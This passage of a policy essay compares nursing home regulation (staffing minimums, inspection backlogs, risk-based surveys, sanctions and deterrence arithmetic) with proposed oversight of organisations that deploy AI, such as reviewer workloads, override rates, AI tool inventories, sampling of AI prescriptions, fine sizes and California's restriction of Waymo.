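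*The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality* (Antwi and Bowblis, 2016) found that a ten-percentage-point increase in turnover led to 2.2 more deficiencies in California homes. The estimate uses changes in unemployment around the Great Recession, because fewer nurses quit when other jobs are scarce. This design is weaker than the Danish one because a recession can affect homes in other ways, for example by changing who can afford to live in them.

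Other studies look at what happens when the supply of workers grows. Grabowski, Gruber and McGarry, in *Immigration, The Long-Term Care Workforce, and Elder Outcomes*, found that immigration increased staffing, mainly among full-time workers, and improved several patient outcomes. In an earlier version of that study, reported in Axios' *Immigration seen as a solution to nursing home labor woes* (2023), assistants' hours per resident rose by 0.7% and registered nurses' hours by 1.1% for every 10% increase in female immigration. Furtado and Ortega (2026) found that local increases in immigration led to fewer falls, fewer pressure ulcers and less use of restraints.

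Governments can also pay homes to hire. *Alleviating Worker Shortages Through Targeted Subsidies* (Gandhi, Olenski and colleagues, 2024) studied a reform that tied Medicaid payments to staffing levels. OrthoAtlanta's article *More Staff Means Better Health Among Nursing Home Residents, Study Says* reports that such a policy raised nurse staffing in Illinois by 12%. It also describes a follow-up study of almost 2.6 million residents, which found only modest improvements in some aspects of health. Illinois's new recruits may take time to become as useful as the experienced nurses Denmark lost, or the state may have gained a different mix of staff.

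### The 2024 staffing minimum

Federal law has long required a registered nurse to be on duty for eight consecutive hours a day, whether a home has 40 residents or 200. In a home with 71 residents, that is less than seven minutes of registered nurse time per resident per day. Homes must also have a licensed nurse present around the clock and enough staff to meet residents' needs, but the law does not define "enough" as a number.

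Morrissey recounts in *Effect of a new staffing standard on the nursing home workforce* that a 2001 study for the government suggested 4.1 hours of nursing per resident per day. The Biden administration's final rule, published in May 2024, set a lower total of 3.48 hours, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses, and required a registered nurse on site at all times. A home with 71 residents would have needed about 39 registered nurse hours a day, almost five times the existing minimum.

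Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in a letter to a senator that the rule would prevent about 13,000 deaths a year. The American Health Care Association, which represents the industry, called it "an impossible standard" and said homes would have to close if it were enforced. The association's 2022 survey, cited by Axios, found moderate to high staffing shortages at 87% of homes.

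The evidence on closures does not support the industry's position. Penn LDI's *The Long-Term Care Experiment Everyone is Watching* describes research on 6,900 homes in which higher staffing minimums increased staffing without causing closures. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 and net revenue by about $546,000. Earlier state rules seem to have helped residents as well. *Revisiting the relationship between nurse staffing and quality of care* (Lin, 2014) used changes to the minimums in eight states and found that registered nurses had a large effect on quality.

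A national rule would be harder to absorb, though. In Ruffini's study, homes covered higher wages partly by charging private residents more and admitting fewer people on Medicaid. Under a national rule, homes could not all attract the same better-paying residents. They would also compete for the same nurses, and Denmark's experience suggests that training and recruitment can take years to fill a shortage. The labour supply objection was therefore stronger than the prediction of closures, and it was a reason to phase the rule in and expand the workforce first.

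Congress instead blocked the rule through a budget law passed in July 2025, which barred CMS from implementing the minimum until 30 September 2034. CMS then repealed the minimum on 3 December 2025, with effect from February 2026. These dates come from Langworthy Watch's *Nursing Home Donations and the Staffing Rule That Disappeared*, a page critical of a congressman who voted for the block. The eight-hour requirement remains.

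### What CMS passes on to the states

Regulators do not always fully use the records they have. In May 2025, HHS OIG's *CMS Use of Staffing Data To Inform State Oversight of Nursing Homes* found that CMS told state agencies which homes had reported no registered nurse hours, but not which had reported some hours and still fallen short of the legal daily minimum of eight. A home with four hours a day could fall short for a whole quarter without CMS telling the state about the shortfall.

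CMS also told states which homes had one star for staffing, but not why they had received that rating. State officials wanted to know, for example, whether a home was short of nurse assistants. CMS rejected a recommendation to identify every home that appeared to break the eight-hour rule. It said it had already acted on a second recommendation, to give states more analysis, but HHS OIG still lists both as unimplemented.

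Since 2019, CMS has given each state a list of the 20% of its homes with the lowest weekend staffing, to guide weekend inspections. HHS OIG's 2021 review found that the list left out one in four of the homes that would have been on it if CMS had adjusted staffing for residents' needs, as it already did for its public ratings.

### Measures for organisations that use AI

An AI deployer could keep similar records of the people who oversee its system. The EU's AI Act requires trained overseers for high-risk systems but does not specify how many. Most of the figures below could come from payroll and system logs.

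| Measure | Nearest nursing home figure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewers per 1,000 decisions | Nursing hours per resident | Reviewers may have other duties |
| Minutes per review | Time spent with each resident | A case can be open on a screen while nobody reads it |
| Share of decisions that reviewers override | None | A low rate can mean an accurate system or inattentive reviewers |
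| Time to respond to an incident | Time to answer a call bell | The deployer may start the clock only when it notices the problem |

The last row needs two figures, one for the time taken to notice the incident and one for the time taken to respond to it. In the Medicare breach, measuring from when OpenAI recorded the incident would have left out almost two thirds of the delay.

These records should also include staff turnover. If Ruffini's explanation is right, experienced assistants give better care in the same number of hours, and experienced reviewers may catch more errors. A deployer should count everyone who leaves, including those who quit in their first two weeks.

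### How much time a reviewer has

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 8,000 claims a day and says that a trained person reviews every decision. It employs 12 reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviewing after breaks, meetings and training. The average time available for a claim is:

12 reviewers × 6 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 8,000 claims = 0.54 minutes, or about 32 seconds

If it takes ten minutes to read a claim and check the evidence, the 12 reviewers can properly examine 432 claims a day, or 5.4% of the total. The office would need about 222 reviewers to examine all of them. It could truthfully say that a person reviews every decision, but for most applicants the reviewer would only glance at the claim and click.

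The office might reasonably reply that its reviewers spend eight minutes on each of the 400 most difficult claims and about nine seconds on each of the others. That may be a good use of their time, but the office should then say that it examines 5% of claims closely. An auditor should ask how the difficult claims are chosen and check a random sample of the rest.

This calculation uses only payroll hours and a count of decisions, so the office cannot improve the result by rewriting its policy on human oversight. The office does have to subtract breaks and other duties from the hours, a step many nursing homes got wrong. The result is an upper limit on the attention each case gets, because reviewers may also be tired or distracted.

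### Whether human review prevents harm

Giving reviewers enough time does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 300 wrong. Two teams of reviewers each override 300 decisions, so both have an override rate of 3%.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 240 | 30 |
| Correct decisions changed to wrong ones | 60 | 270 |
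| Errors after review | 120 | 540 |

The first team removes more than half of the errors, while the second makes the system worse than having no review. An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell the two teams apart. They would need to find out which decisions were right, for example by asking experts to decide a random sample again without seeing the earlier answers.

Nursing hours are useful to regulators because researchers have linked them to deaths. A similar link between these measures of human review and outcomes is still an assumption, so a legal minimum number of reviewers would be premature. Very low figures can still show that meaningful review is impossible, but higher figures do not show that review works.

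A deployer could test whether longer reviews reduce errors. The benefits office could randomly assign claims to a 30-second or ten-minute review, then have independent experts decide the same claims again. If longer reviews reduced the error rate from 3% to 2%, the office would need about 3,800 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The AI system handles that many claims in a day, but experts would need nearly 1,300 hours to decide both groups' claims again at ten minutes each.

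## Deciding where to send a limited number of inspectors

Regulators can use payroll records to identify homes that are short of nurses, but inspectors still have to visit. State agencies have too few inspectors to visit every home on time, so they must choose where to go first and how thoroughly to inspect. AI regulators will face the same choice with less information, because nobody has a full list of the organisations that use AI.

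### Why inspections run late

In May 2023, an official from the office of the federal health department's inspector general told senators that about a quarter of nursing homes were overdue for a routine inspection. The committee's chairman said at the same hearing, published as *Residents at Risk* (Senate Special Committee on Aging, 2023), that one in nine homes had gone two years without one. The backlog was smaller by May 2026, when about 13% of homes had not had a routine inspection in the previous 15 months, according to KFF.

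The main cause is a shortage of inspectors, most of whom are nurses who can earn more elsewhere. The committee's staff found that at least a fifth of inspector posts were vacant in 32 state agencies, and at least half in nine. The highest vacancy rates were 83% in Kentucky and 80% in Alabama, according to *Nursing home inspection staff troubles increasing* in Becker's Hospital Review. Alabama still had the largest backlog of any state in August 2026. Kentucky was not among the eight worst states in Talbot and colleagues' database, so a state can apparently recover from a severe shortage.

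Funding is also limited. The chairman put federal spending on nursing home oversight at less than 80 cents per resident per day, or roughly $320 million a year. CMS says Congress has kept the inspection budget flat since 2015, and states' complaint work has grown by more than 20% over the same period, according to PALTmed.

The delays began before the pandemic, which made them worse. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Should Take Further Action To Address States With Poor Performance* (2022) found that 28 of 52 state agencies missed the same performance targets for at least three years in a row between 2015 and 2018. Most of the missed targets concerned timeliness. CMS consistently responded by asking for a plan of correction, which does little to help an agency that cannot hire nurses.

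The 2025 federal government shutdown also affected inspections, though how much is unclear. KFF links it to a cut in the federal inspections that check the states' work. A New Jersey health official blamed late state inspections on federal closures and interrupted funding.

*Auditor finds state nursing home inspections are often delayed* (Stainton, 2026) reports that New Jersey had eight inspection teams, down from 12, and that by February 2026 it was inspecting homes every 20 months on average. To reach the required average of 12 months, each team would have to do about 44 routine inspections a year. At the national average of 4.9 days on site, those inspections would take each team 214 days, not counting time to write reports, revisit homes or investigate the 1,000 or more complaints the state handles each year. With 12 teams, each would need 143 days.

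### Letting complaints decide

Regulators can send inspectors where people report trouble. Complaint investigations produce about a quarter of all deficiencies, and they have an advantage over routine visits because inspectors arrive knowing what to look for. A complaint can also bring inspectors to a home in the months after a routine inspection, when managers would otherwise not expect a visit.

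A regulator that relied on complaints alone would tend to neglect the people least able to make them, because somebody has to notice a problem and know whom to tell. A watchful daughter who visits every day is likely to do both, but a resident with advanced dementia and no visitors depends on staff, who may be reporting their own colleagues or themselves.

Complaints also lose value quickly, because bruises fade and witnesses forget or change jobs. In New Jersey, more than 80% of complaint visits were late. In one case that called for a visit within three days, inspectors took 215 days. Officials had put nearly a quarter of complaints in the wrong category, which added to the delays. A regulator therefore needs skilled people to sort complaints as well as people to investigate them.

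Routine and complaint inspections compete for the same staff. The Senate committee's chairman argued that infrequent inspections had led more families to complain, and the head of the state agencies' association told the committee that complaints alleging immediate jeopardy had risen by 102% since 2015. Inspectors have to investigate these complaints first, which delays routine inspections further. If problems then go unnoticed for longer, more of them will lead to complaints.

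### Letting past results decide

The other way is to predict which homes are most likely to have problems. Regulators have long done this for homes with the worst records. Those in the Special Focus Facility programme must have a routine inspection at least every six months, according to LAO's *CMS Updates Special Focus Facilities Program* (2026), a trade bulletin. CMS has also told states to consider how common falls are when they pick homes for the programme. If states use the homes' own reports, they may pick homes that report falls more honestly.

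The shorter "risk-based" inspection that CMS introduced in September applies the same idea to the best-performing homes. The law firm Hall Render's *Skilled Nursing Update* (2026) lists the 11 conditions in CMS's original July instructions that make a home ineligible for it.

| Area | What rules a home out |
|---|---|
| Ratings | Fewer than five stars overall, or fewer than three for staffing |
| Inspection record | A score in the worse half of the state; a finding of actual harm, immediate jeopardy or "substandard quality of care" in the last cycle; more than 18 months since the last routine inspection; candidacy for the Special Focus programme |
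| Data | A failed audit of payroll records or resident assessments; two or more residents aged 65 or over who gained a schizophrenia diagnosis after admission |
| Other | A new owner since the last routine inspection; a waiver from staffing rules |

The public measure of antipsychotic use leaves out residents diagnosed with schizophrenia, so a home could use false diagnoses to hide sedation. The schizophrenia rule can help detect this because new cases are rare in old age.

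Every quarter, CMS sends each state a new list of homes that qualify for a short inspection, and a home usually stays eligible for six months. Before starting a short inspection, the state must check for recent trouble. It must do a full inspection instead if, for example, a complaint investigation has since found abuse of any grade, or more than three moderately serious complaints are pending. States may also choose a full inspection if they are worried about residents' safety.

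A short inspection takes about half the usual time on site. CMS argues that this will give inspectors more time for complaints and for homes where residents are in more danger. The agency also expects the gold trophy on Care Compare to encourage homes to improve, for instance by hiring enough staff to earn a third star.

### How much time the short inspection saves

The saving is modest. If 12% of homes get an inspection that takes half as long, total time on site falls by about 6%. If those homes also get three inspectors instead of four, inspectors' working days fall by about 7.5%. The head of New Jersey's nursing home association told Stainton that the new system would reduce the backlog. It may, but it cannot make up for the third of its teams that the state has lost.

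The 18-month rule also makes the saving smallest in the states that need it most. As of August, 86% of Alabama's homes had gone at least two years without a routine inspection, so at most 14% could qualify, even if all of them had five stars. In Iowa, 75 of 393 homes (19%) qualify. The rule is sensible, since a two-year-old inspection is a poor reason to look less closely. But Alabama will have to catch up on full inspections before it can use many short ones.

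### Whether a good record justifies a lighter check

The Long Term Care Community Coalition wants CMS to withdraw the policy. It argues that inspectors miss too many violations for a clean record to mean much, and that a home can get worse quickly when its managers leave or its owners cut spending. Its guide for ombudsmen, *CMS Risk-Based Surveys* (2026), advises them to apply "heightened scrutiny" to homes with a trophy.

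The evidence supports part of this argument. Chen and Dillender found that residents survive at higher rates in better-rated homes, so past results are somewhat informative. But Gandhi and colleagues estimate that much of what an inspection reveals about a home's current quality is out of date within months. A home that cut its nursing hours the week after CMS issued a list could remain eligible for months.

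*Ten Iowa care facilities cited for abuse have federal ‘gold trophy’ status* (Kauffman, 2026) reports a count by the National Consumer Voice for Quality Long-Term Care, another campaign group that opposes the policy. The group found that inspectors had cited 173 of the 1,699 homes that met the trophy criteria for problems related to abuse or neglect between April 2025 and July 2026. Only 42 of those homes were cited for abuse or neglect itself. The most common problem, at 100 homes, was failing to report incidents to the state.

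The group's figures do not show whether trophy homes are better or worse than others, because there is no matching count for the other 13,000 or so. The reporting failures should still worry CMS. The safety check before a short inspection depends on the state having heard about recent trouble, so the check can't distinguish a home that does not report abuse from one where none has occurred.

People outside the home could fill some of this gap. *Federal nursing home inspection changes raise concerns among advocates for residents* (Knapp, 2026) reports that Consumer Voice said in July that CMS had not explained whether states must consider ombudsmen's concerns before choosing a short inspection, or whether residents will be told about one in advance. States could ask the ombudsman for a view every quarter and still keep inspections unannounced, which they could not do if they told residents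 the date.

Even LeadingAge, which had asked for the policy for years, says it depends on inspectors identifying harm consistently. The criteria account for differences in strictness between states by comparing a home's inspection score only with others in its state, but the rule on actual harm has no such adjustment. Harm or immediate jeopardy accounts for 14.1% of citations in South Dakota and 5.3% nationally, according to the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Nursing Home Citations & Penalties*. If some of that gap comes from stricter grading, South Dakota's homes will find it harder to qualify than equally good homes elsewhere.

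Homes may also aim to meet the criteria rather than to improve care. Steven Littlehale, an industry consultant who supports the policy, lists this among its risks in *How Will New Risk-Based Surveys Work?* (Connole, 2026). The risk depends on the criterion. Hiring nurses to reach three stars probably helps residents, but disputing every G-level finding until the state downgrades it does not.

### What the pilot can and cannot settle

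From 2023, CMS tested the short inspection in more than 100 homes across 22 states. CMS reports that short inspections found violations and risks to residents at rates comparable to full ones. If that is right, much of the objection no longer holds, because inspectors would lose very little by spending less time in each home.

However, CMS's announcement does not include the number of deficiencies found by each method, and in a test this small, the results could look "comparable" even if short inspections missed many serious deficiencies. Suppose full inspections find a serious deficiency in 10% of good homes and short ones find one in only 5%. A trial with 100 homes in each group would have only about a one in four chance of detecting that difference, so the pilot is better evidence about common deficiencies than about rare and dangerous ones.

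CMS could answer the question in the national programme by giving full inspections to some qualifying homes at random. If it chose a fifth of the 1,699 homes, it would have a more than 80% chance of detecting the same difference, and would give up a fifth of the time saved. Because the choice would be random, it would also stop homes from counting on a light inspection.

When homes with few findings get shorter inspections, the system may confirm its own predictions. A less thorough inspection may find less, and a home with fewer findings keeps its good standing and its short inspections. Federal checks will probably not correct this, because CMS tells its regional offices to give priority to homes with signs of risk, past violations, allegations or media attention, and a quiet five-star home has none of these.

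### Finding the organisations that use AI

Deciding where to send inspectors depends on knowing which homes exist. Anyone can look up the citations of 14,624 nursing homes by name. Because New Jersey's auditors had a complete list of homes, they could report that more than a quarter had gone two years without an inspection. If a regulator doesn't know which hospitals use AI to rank emergency patients, it can't calculate what share of them it has checked or draw a random sample.

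A government can struggle to list even its own AI systems. The New York State comptroller audited how New York City's agencies govern AI and published a follow-up in 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, three years after the first audit, the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools. The city relied on agencies to report what they used, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its latest annual report on algorithmic tools listed a record number, which could reflect better reporting, more AI or both.

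This should be an easier case than most, since the city can give its agencies orders and see what they buy. A state that wanted to list private deployers could do neither. California's new public register will not help much, because it covers AI auditors rather than the companies they audit.

A regulator could estimate how incomplete its list of AI tools is by comparing it with another list. Suppose agencies report 60 tools, purchasing records show 50, and 30 appear in both. The capture-recapture method, which biologists use to count fish, gives an estimate of about 100 tools (60 × 50 / 30). The two lists together contain 80. The true number is probably higher than 100, because free tools and tools that staff built may be missing from both lists.

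A useful register would start with systems that can do serious harm and record who uses them, for what decisions, how many people they affect and which model version they run. A fault can affect every site that uses the same model, so after confirming one complaint, a regulator could use the recorded versions to decide where to send its next 50 requests for records.

### Reducing checks on an AI system over time

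Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that lets an AI system prescribe medicine. Doctors review every case at first and only a weekly sample later. The reasoning is similar to that of risk-based inspection, where a good record leads to lighter checks so that reviewers can spend their time where it is more useful.

Utah's approach has two advantages over nursing home inspection. The record consists of the system's actual decisions, whereas a nursing home's record is based largely on a few days a year when staff knew inspectors were there. Checking also continues every week, so a decline could show up much sooner than in a home that can go 15 months between routine visits.

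If doctors reviewed the first 100 prescriptions and found no dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. How far to relax the checks after a clean start should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do, since a rate that is tolerable for a mild skin cream would be unacceptable for a blood thinner.

Weekly samples can also be slow to catch a sudden change. Suppose a system writes 200 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 20 of them at random, and a software update makes 2% of prescriptions dangerous. The doctor has a 33% chance of seeing a dangerous one in the first week and an 80% chance within four weeks, by which time the system will have written about 16 dangerous prescriptions.

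CMS's criteria address this problem well. A nursing home with a new owner loses its right to a short inspection because its record reflects the old management. Similarly, an AI system could return to full review whenever its model changes or the deployer starts using it for a different group of patients. The deployer would have to report the change, but its software logs would make a false report easy to expose.

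### Whether people can complain about an AI decision

Sampling needs staff, so AI regulators will be tempted to wait for complaints. This will work better for failures that the people affected can recognize. A passenger knows when a driverless taxi has stopped on a railway crossing, and someone who gets the wrong opening hours for a polling station from a chatbot may find out when they arrive and the door is locked. But a patient to whom an AI system gives too low a priority may not notice the error, because many patients wait a long time.

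Some faults can't be detected from one person's case, even when the deployer is open about using AI. A woman whose loan application fails may not know that the lender accepted men with the same income and debts. Nursing home residents and their relatives can at least compare this week's care with last week's, or with the care the person in the next bed gets. Finding such faults in lending or hiring requires comparing many cases, which usually takes access to the deployer's records.

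Complaint counts could also lead regulators to inspect the wrong deployers. Suppose one lender's system wrongly rejects 500 people, and only 1% complain because the lender never mentions AI. Another lender's system wrongly rejects 100 people, but 10% complain because every rejection letter explains how the system was used and where to object. The regulator receives five complaints about the worse lender and ten about the better one.

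Regulators should still take complaints, because complaints can reveal kinds of failure that no auditor thought to test for. Since some people do not complain, regulators could also contact a random sample of those affected, including some whose applications succeeded, and ask what happened, much as inspectors interview nursing home residents who have not complained.

People also need somewhere to complain. The comptroller found that New York City had no formal process for public concerns about its AI systems. A new city office, due to be set up by June 2026, was supposed to create one. By the end of the summer the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work. A later section covers how complaints have worked under a separate city law on hiring software.

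## What happens after a violation is found

An inspection protects residents only if the home then fixes what the inspectors found. Most homes get a chance to do so before they lose any money. If they don't fix the problems, regulators can fine them, refuse to pay for new residents and finally end their Medicare and Medicaid funding.

### The plan of correction and the revisit

A home's plan of correction must cover every deficiency graded B or higher. CMS regards the plan only as an "allegation of compliance", according to LeadingAge's *CMS Issues Revisions to Review and Approval of Plans of Correction*. If a state agency cannot approve a plan after two attempts, CMS tells the agency to ask whether the home is ready for a revisit.

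The state agency must confirm that the home has corrected any deficiency graded D or higher. Documents such as a repair receipt or a training sign-in sheet are sometimes enough. But a sign-in sheet cannot show whether staff now lift residents safely, so CMS's manual calls revisits "almost always necessary".

State agencies often lacked sufficient evidence that nursing homes had corrected their deficiencies. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019) summarises audits of nine agencies, with a random sample of 100 deficiencies from each. Seven agencies did not always verify corrections, and they lacked sufficient evidence for 326 of their 700 sampled deficiencies (47%). Six of them routinely accepted the home's correction plan as confirmation for less serious deficiencies. Three had software problems that affected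 their records, so inspectors may have checked some corrections without keeping the evidence.

Counting repeat deficiencies is a poor substitute for checking whether homes corrected their problems, because inspectors who record few deficiencies will also record few repeats. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Home Deficiencies in Each State, Calendar Years 2013-2017*, 65% of Delaware's homes had at least one repeat deficiency in that period, compared with 1% in Rhode Island. Rhode Island's homes were not necessarily better at correcting problems. The state's inspectors recorded fewer deficiencies in total than Alaska's, even though Rhode Island had 84 homes and Alaska had 18.

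### Fines, refused payments and termination

State agencies usually propose sanctions, and CMS's regional offices decide whether to impose them. In a 2007 review, GAO reported how often regulators used each sanction nationally in fiscal years 2000 to 2005.

| Sanction | Share of all sanctions | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 54% | None |
| Refusal of payment for new admissions | 26% | 15 days, or 2 in immediate jeopardy |
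| Required training, a plan written by regulators, an outside monitor or a temporary manager | 19% | Usually the same |
| Termination from Medicare and Medicaid | Under 1% | The same |

CMS can fine a home for each day it breaks a rule or for each instance. At the time of the review, daily fines ranged from $50 to $3,000, or up to $10,000 for immediate jeopardy. CMS now adjusts the amounts for inflation every year. Fines can cover days before the inspectors arrived, so a home cannot avoid a fine by fixing the problem quickly. But a home that appeals does not have to pay until the appeal ends, which can take years. A home that gave up its right to appeal got an automatic 35% reduction.

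When CMS refuses payment for new admissions, Medicare and Medicaid continue to pay for current residents. The sanction therefore costs homes the most when they take many short-stay patients from hospitals, and much less when they are full of long-term residents. CMS must impose the sanction if a home has not corrected its deficiencies within three months, or if three routine inspections in a row find substandard care. A home that corrects the problem during the notice period avoids the sanction.

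When residents are in immediate jeopardy, regulators must either terminate the home's Medicare or Medicaid agreement within 23 days or appoint a temporary manager to remove the danger. For other deficiencies, they must terminate the agreement if the home has not corrected them within six months.

CMS rarely uses termination, because closing a home forces its residents to move. They may end up far from their families, and those with dementia need a home with enough staff and space in a suitable unit. Officials in some states still see termination as a good outcome, because it stops a dangerous home from providing poor care. Managers of a bad home can guess that CMS is reluctant to close it, especially if nearby homes have no spare beds, and this weakens the threat.

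CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Chapters 5 and 7* (2026) took effect on 30 April. They clarify when a state can check corrections without visiting and, as the inspector general had asked, what a plan of correction must contain. They also reflect a 2024 rule that gives CMS more freedom to impose both daily and per-instance fines. CMS planned to show per-instance fines on Care Compare from 24 June 2026, which could make even a small fine costly if it deters families from choosing the home.

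### Homes that improve and relapse

GAO reviewed 63 homes in four states, all with a history of harming residents. Almost half repeatedly corrected their deficiencies and then broke the rules again, and 19 did so at least four times. Over the six years reviewed, inspectors cited the 63 homes 444 times for harming residents. CMS terminated two of them for poor quality. Another nine closed voluntarily, including two that inspectors had cited for harm 21 and 26 times.

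Mild penalties are part of the explanation. The median daily fine for these homes, outside immediate jeopardy, was $500 in the first three years and $350 in the next three. Under CMS policy, homes that repeatedly harmed residents were to be penalised without first being given time to improve, but CMS did not do this in 15 of the 69 cases that qualified. The policy also counted a second serious deficiency only if the home had corrected the first, so a home that had fixed nothing could avoid the penalty.

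These homes do not represent nursing homes in general, because GAO originally chose them for their bad records. Homes in the Special Focus Facility programme are also unrepresentative, because they are chosen from those with some of the worst inspection results in their states. The programme has had 88 places since 2014. To graduate, a home must get through two routine inspections in a row, and any complaint investigations, without a serious deficiency, which for this programme generally means one graded F or above.

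The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS’s Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025) found that 318 (64%) of the 495 homes that graduated from the programme between 2013 and 2022 had another serious deficiency within three years. Among those homes, 38% had a deficiency that put residents in immediate jeopardy. Seventeen graduates did badly enough to return to the programme, one of them twice. The inspector general concluded that the programme had not produced lasting improvements.

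That conclusion may be too harsh, because the report does not show how many ordinary homes would fail the same test. In KFF's recent data, about 28% of all homes had a deficiency involving actual harm or immediate jeopardy in a single inspection cycle. If every home faced that risk independently each year, 63% would have at least one such deficiency within three years. The same homes tend to fail repeatedly, which would lower that figure, but the programme also counts many widespread failures that caused no harm, which would raise it. Graduates may therefore have fallen back to near the average, which would still be an improvement for homes that started among the worst.

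The inspector general has better evidence that CMS relied too heavily on fines. Of the homes it sanctioned in the programme, CMS fined 86%, gave 37% a specific plan to follow and required training at 15%. One home received 11 fines in just over three years and no other kind of sanction. Between 2013 and 2022, only 12 homes got an outside monitor and three got a temporary manager. CMS blames its flat budget and a shortage of qualified managers.

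The median fine was $9,750. Graduates that went three years without relapsing had 3.87 hours of nursing per resident per day, while those that relapsed had 3.56. In a home with 71 residents, that is a difference of 22 hours a day. If an hour of care costs $30, the median fine would pay for about 15 days of those extra hours. The staffing difference is only a correlation, so the extra hours may not be what prevented relapses.

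CMS rejected recommendations to use more non-financial sanctions and to consider ownership when choosing homes for the programme. The HHS Office of Inspector General closed both recommendations as unimplemented in mid-2026. In October 2022, CMS had decided to monitor homes for three years after they graduated from the programme, but the study ended too early to measure the effect.

### Citations that changed behaviour

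Chen and Dillender found more encouraging results when they examined individual citations. They chose 14 kinds of citation whose results they could measure and followed homes cited between 2017 and 2019. They compared how each home's record changed after the citation with changes at homes that did not receive that citation between 2015 and 2021.

| What inspectors cited | What happened afterwards |
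|---|---|
| No registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day | Violations fell by more than 40% |
| No qualified full-time social worker in a large home | More homes employed one |
| Poor policies on flu and pneumococcal vaccines | More residents were vaccinated |
| Late assessments of residents, or late data | More arrived on time |
| Not enough nurses | No clear change in nurse hours |
| Unnecessary restraints or sedating drugs | No clear change in their use |
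| Failures in pharmacists' work | No clear change in pharmacists' hours |

The improvement in registered nurse cover lasted for at least two years. The results were similar when Chen and Dillender left out the two weeks on either side of each inspection, so the improvement was not just a response to the next visit. They also found little sign that the homes had been cited in an unusually bad quarter and then returned to normal. However, some of the improvement could be better record-keeping, since the nursing figures come from the homes' own payroll data.

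The successful citations mostly involved rules that inspectors can check easily. An inspector can easily check whether a nurse worked eight hours, but a home can dispute whether it had "enough" nurses. A manager who breaks the eight-hour rule again can expect another citation.

Penalties may also matter. Pressure ulcers seemed to decline after a citation even though the rule on them is vague. Inspectors tend to give these citations high severity grades, which lead to larger fines. Chen and Dillender did not have data on the fine for each citation, so they used scope and severity as a proxy for it. With only 14 kinds of citation, they could not separate the effect of clear rules from the effect of higher fines. Clear rules also make improvements easier to measure.

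For most citations, homes did not improve in areas inspectors had not cited, and nearby homes did not improve either. This helps reconcile the study with the record of the worst homes. Inspectors apply about 200 standards, so a home can fix every cited problem and still fail the next inspection on other standards.

A rule for AI deployers could similarly require a trained person to spend at least two minutes on every rejected benefits claim, rather than "meaningful" human oversight. An auditor could check the two-minute rule from logs. But if two minutes were too short to catch mistakes, a deployer could follow the rule and still miss them, just as a home can meet the eight-hour rule and still be short of nurses.

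### When breaking a rule pays

A company that cares only about money gains from breaking a rule when:

saving from the violation > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a nursing home saves $50,000 by leaving a post empty, has a 30% chance of getting caught, and would be fined $20,000 if caught. The expected penalty is $6,000 (0.3 × $20,000), so the home comes out $44,000 ahead on average. The fine would have to be at least $166,667 ($50,000 ÷ 0.3) to remove the gain. If the home could get 35% off by not appealing, the fine before the discount would have to be about $256,000.

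The chance of detection is lower than the chance of an inspection, because inspectors miss some deficiencies and grade others too low. If the chance of detection fell from 30% to 20%, perhaps because the home qualified for a shorter inspection, the necessary fine would rise to $250,000. If better records raised it to 60%, a fine of about $83,000 would be enough.

Daily fines and the money a home saves by breaking the rules both grow with the length of the violation. A home that saves $400 a day by cutting a shift would still profit despite a $350 daily fine, even if inspectors caught every violation and backdated the fine to the first day.

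The calculation leaves out other deterrents, such as lost residents, lawsuits and the manager's own conscience. It also assumes the violation is a choice. If a home cannot find nurses, a higher fine will not help it find them, and paying the fine may leave less money for care. Very large penalties can also make inspectors reluctant to give the grades that trigger them. Raising the chance of detection avoids some of these problems, and should cost less for AI systems that keep good logs than for nursing homes.

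### How large the AI fines are

The American audit proposals mostly set fines in fixed amounts, so the same fine matters much less to a larger company. This table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of a company that only just qualifies for each set of rules.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Revenue at the threshold | Fine as a share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $500 million | 0.2% |
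| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $500 million | 0.6% |
| FRONTIER Act, audit rules, lower tier | $1 million | $50 million | 2% |
| FRONTIER Act, audit rules, top tier | $1 million | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | $5 billion (top tier) | 0.2% for each day |
| EU AI Act, deployers' duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | None | At least 3% |

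California's two laws are left out because they set no fine for the audited company. For companies well above the thresholds, the American percentages are even smaller. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

The Illinois fine is probably large enough to stop a developer from skipping its audit. The developer has to publish a summary, so people would notice if it were missing, and $1 million may well be more than the audit costs.

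A $1 million fine is a much weaker deterrent against breaking safety promises that only an insider or a good auditor could check. If the chance of detection is 30%, the fine cancels the expected gain only from violations that save $300,000 or less. Suppose a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $9.6 million a week, would lose a tenth of one week's revenue by delaying a release to finish a promised safety test. The fine would have to be about $3.2 million to offset the roughly $960,000 saved by skipping the test, which is more than Illinois can charge even for a repeat violation.

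Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost a developer far more than the fine, but only if someone discovers the violation. A fine based on revenue, as in the EU, at least grows with the company.

### Taking Waymo's cars off the freeway

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict where a company runs driverless cars, which is more direct than a fine, because nobody can run them in the state without its permit. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo, a driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another had apparently tried to get around a line of traffic that the highway patrol was holding back. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026)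 also reports that the DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard".

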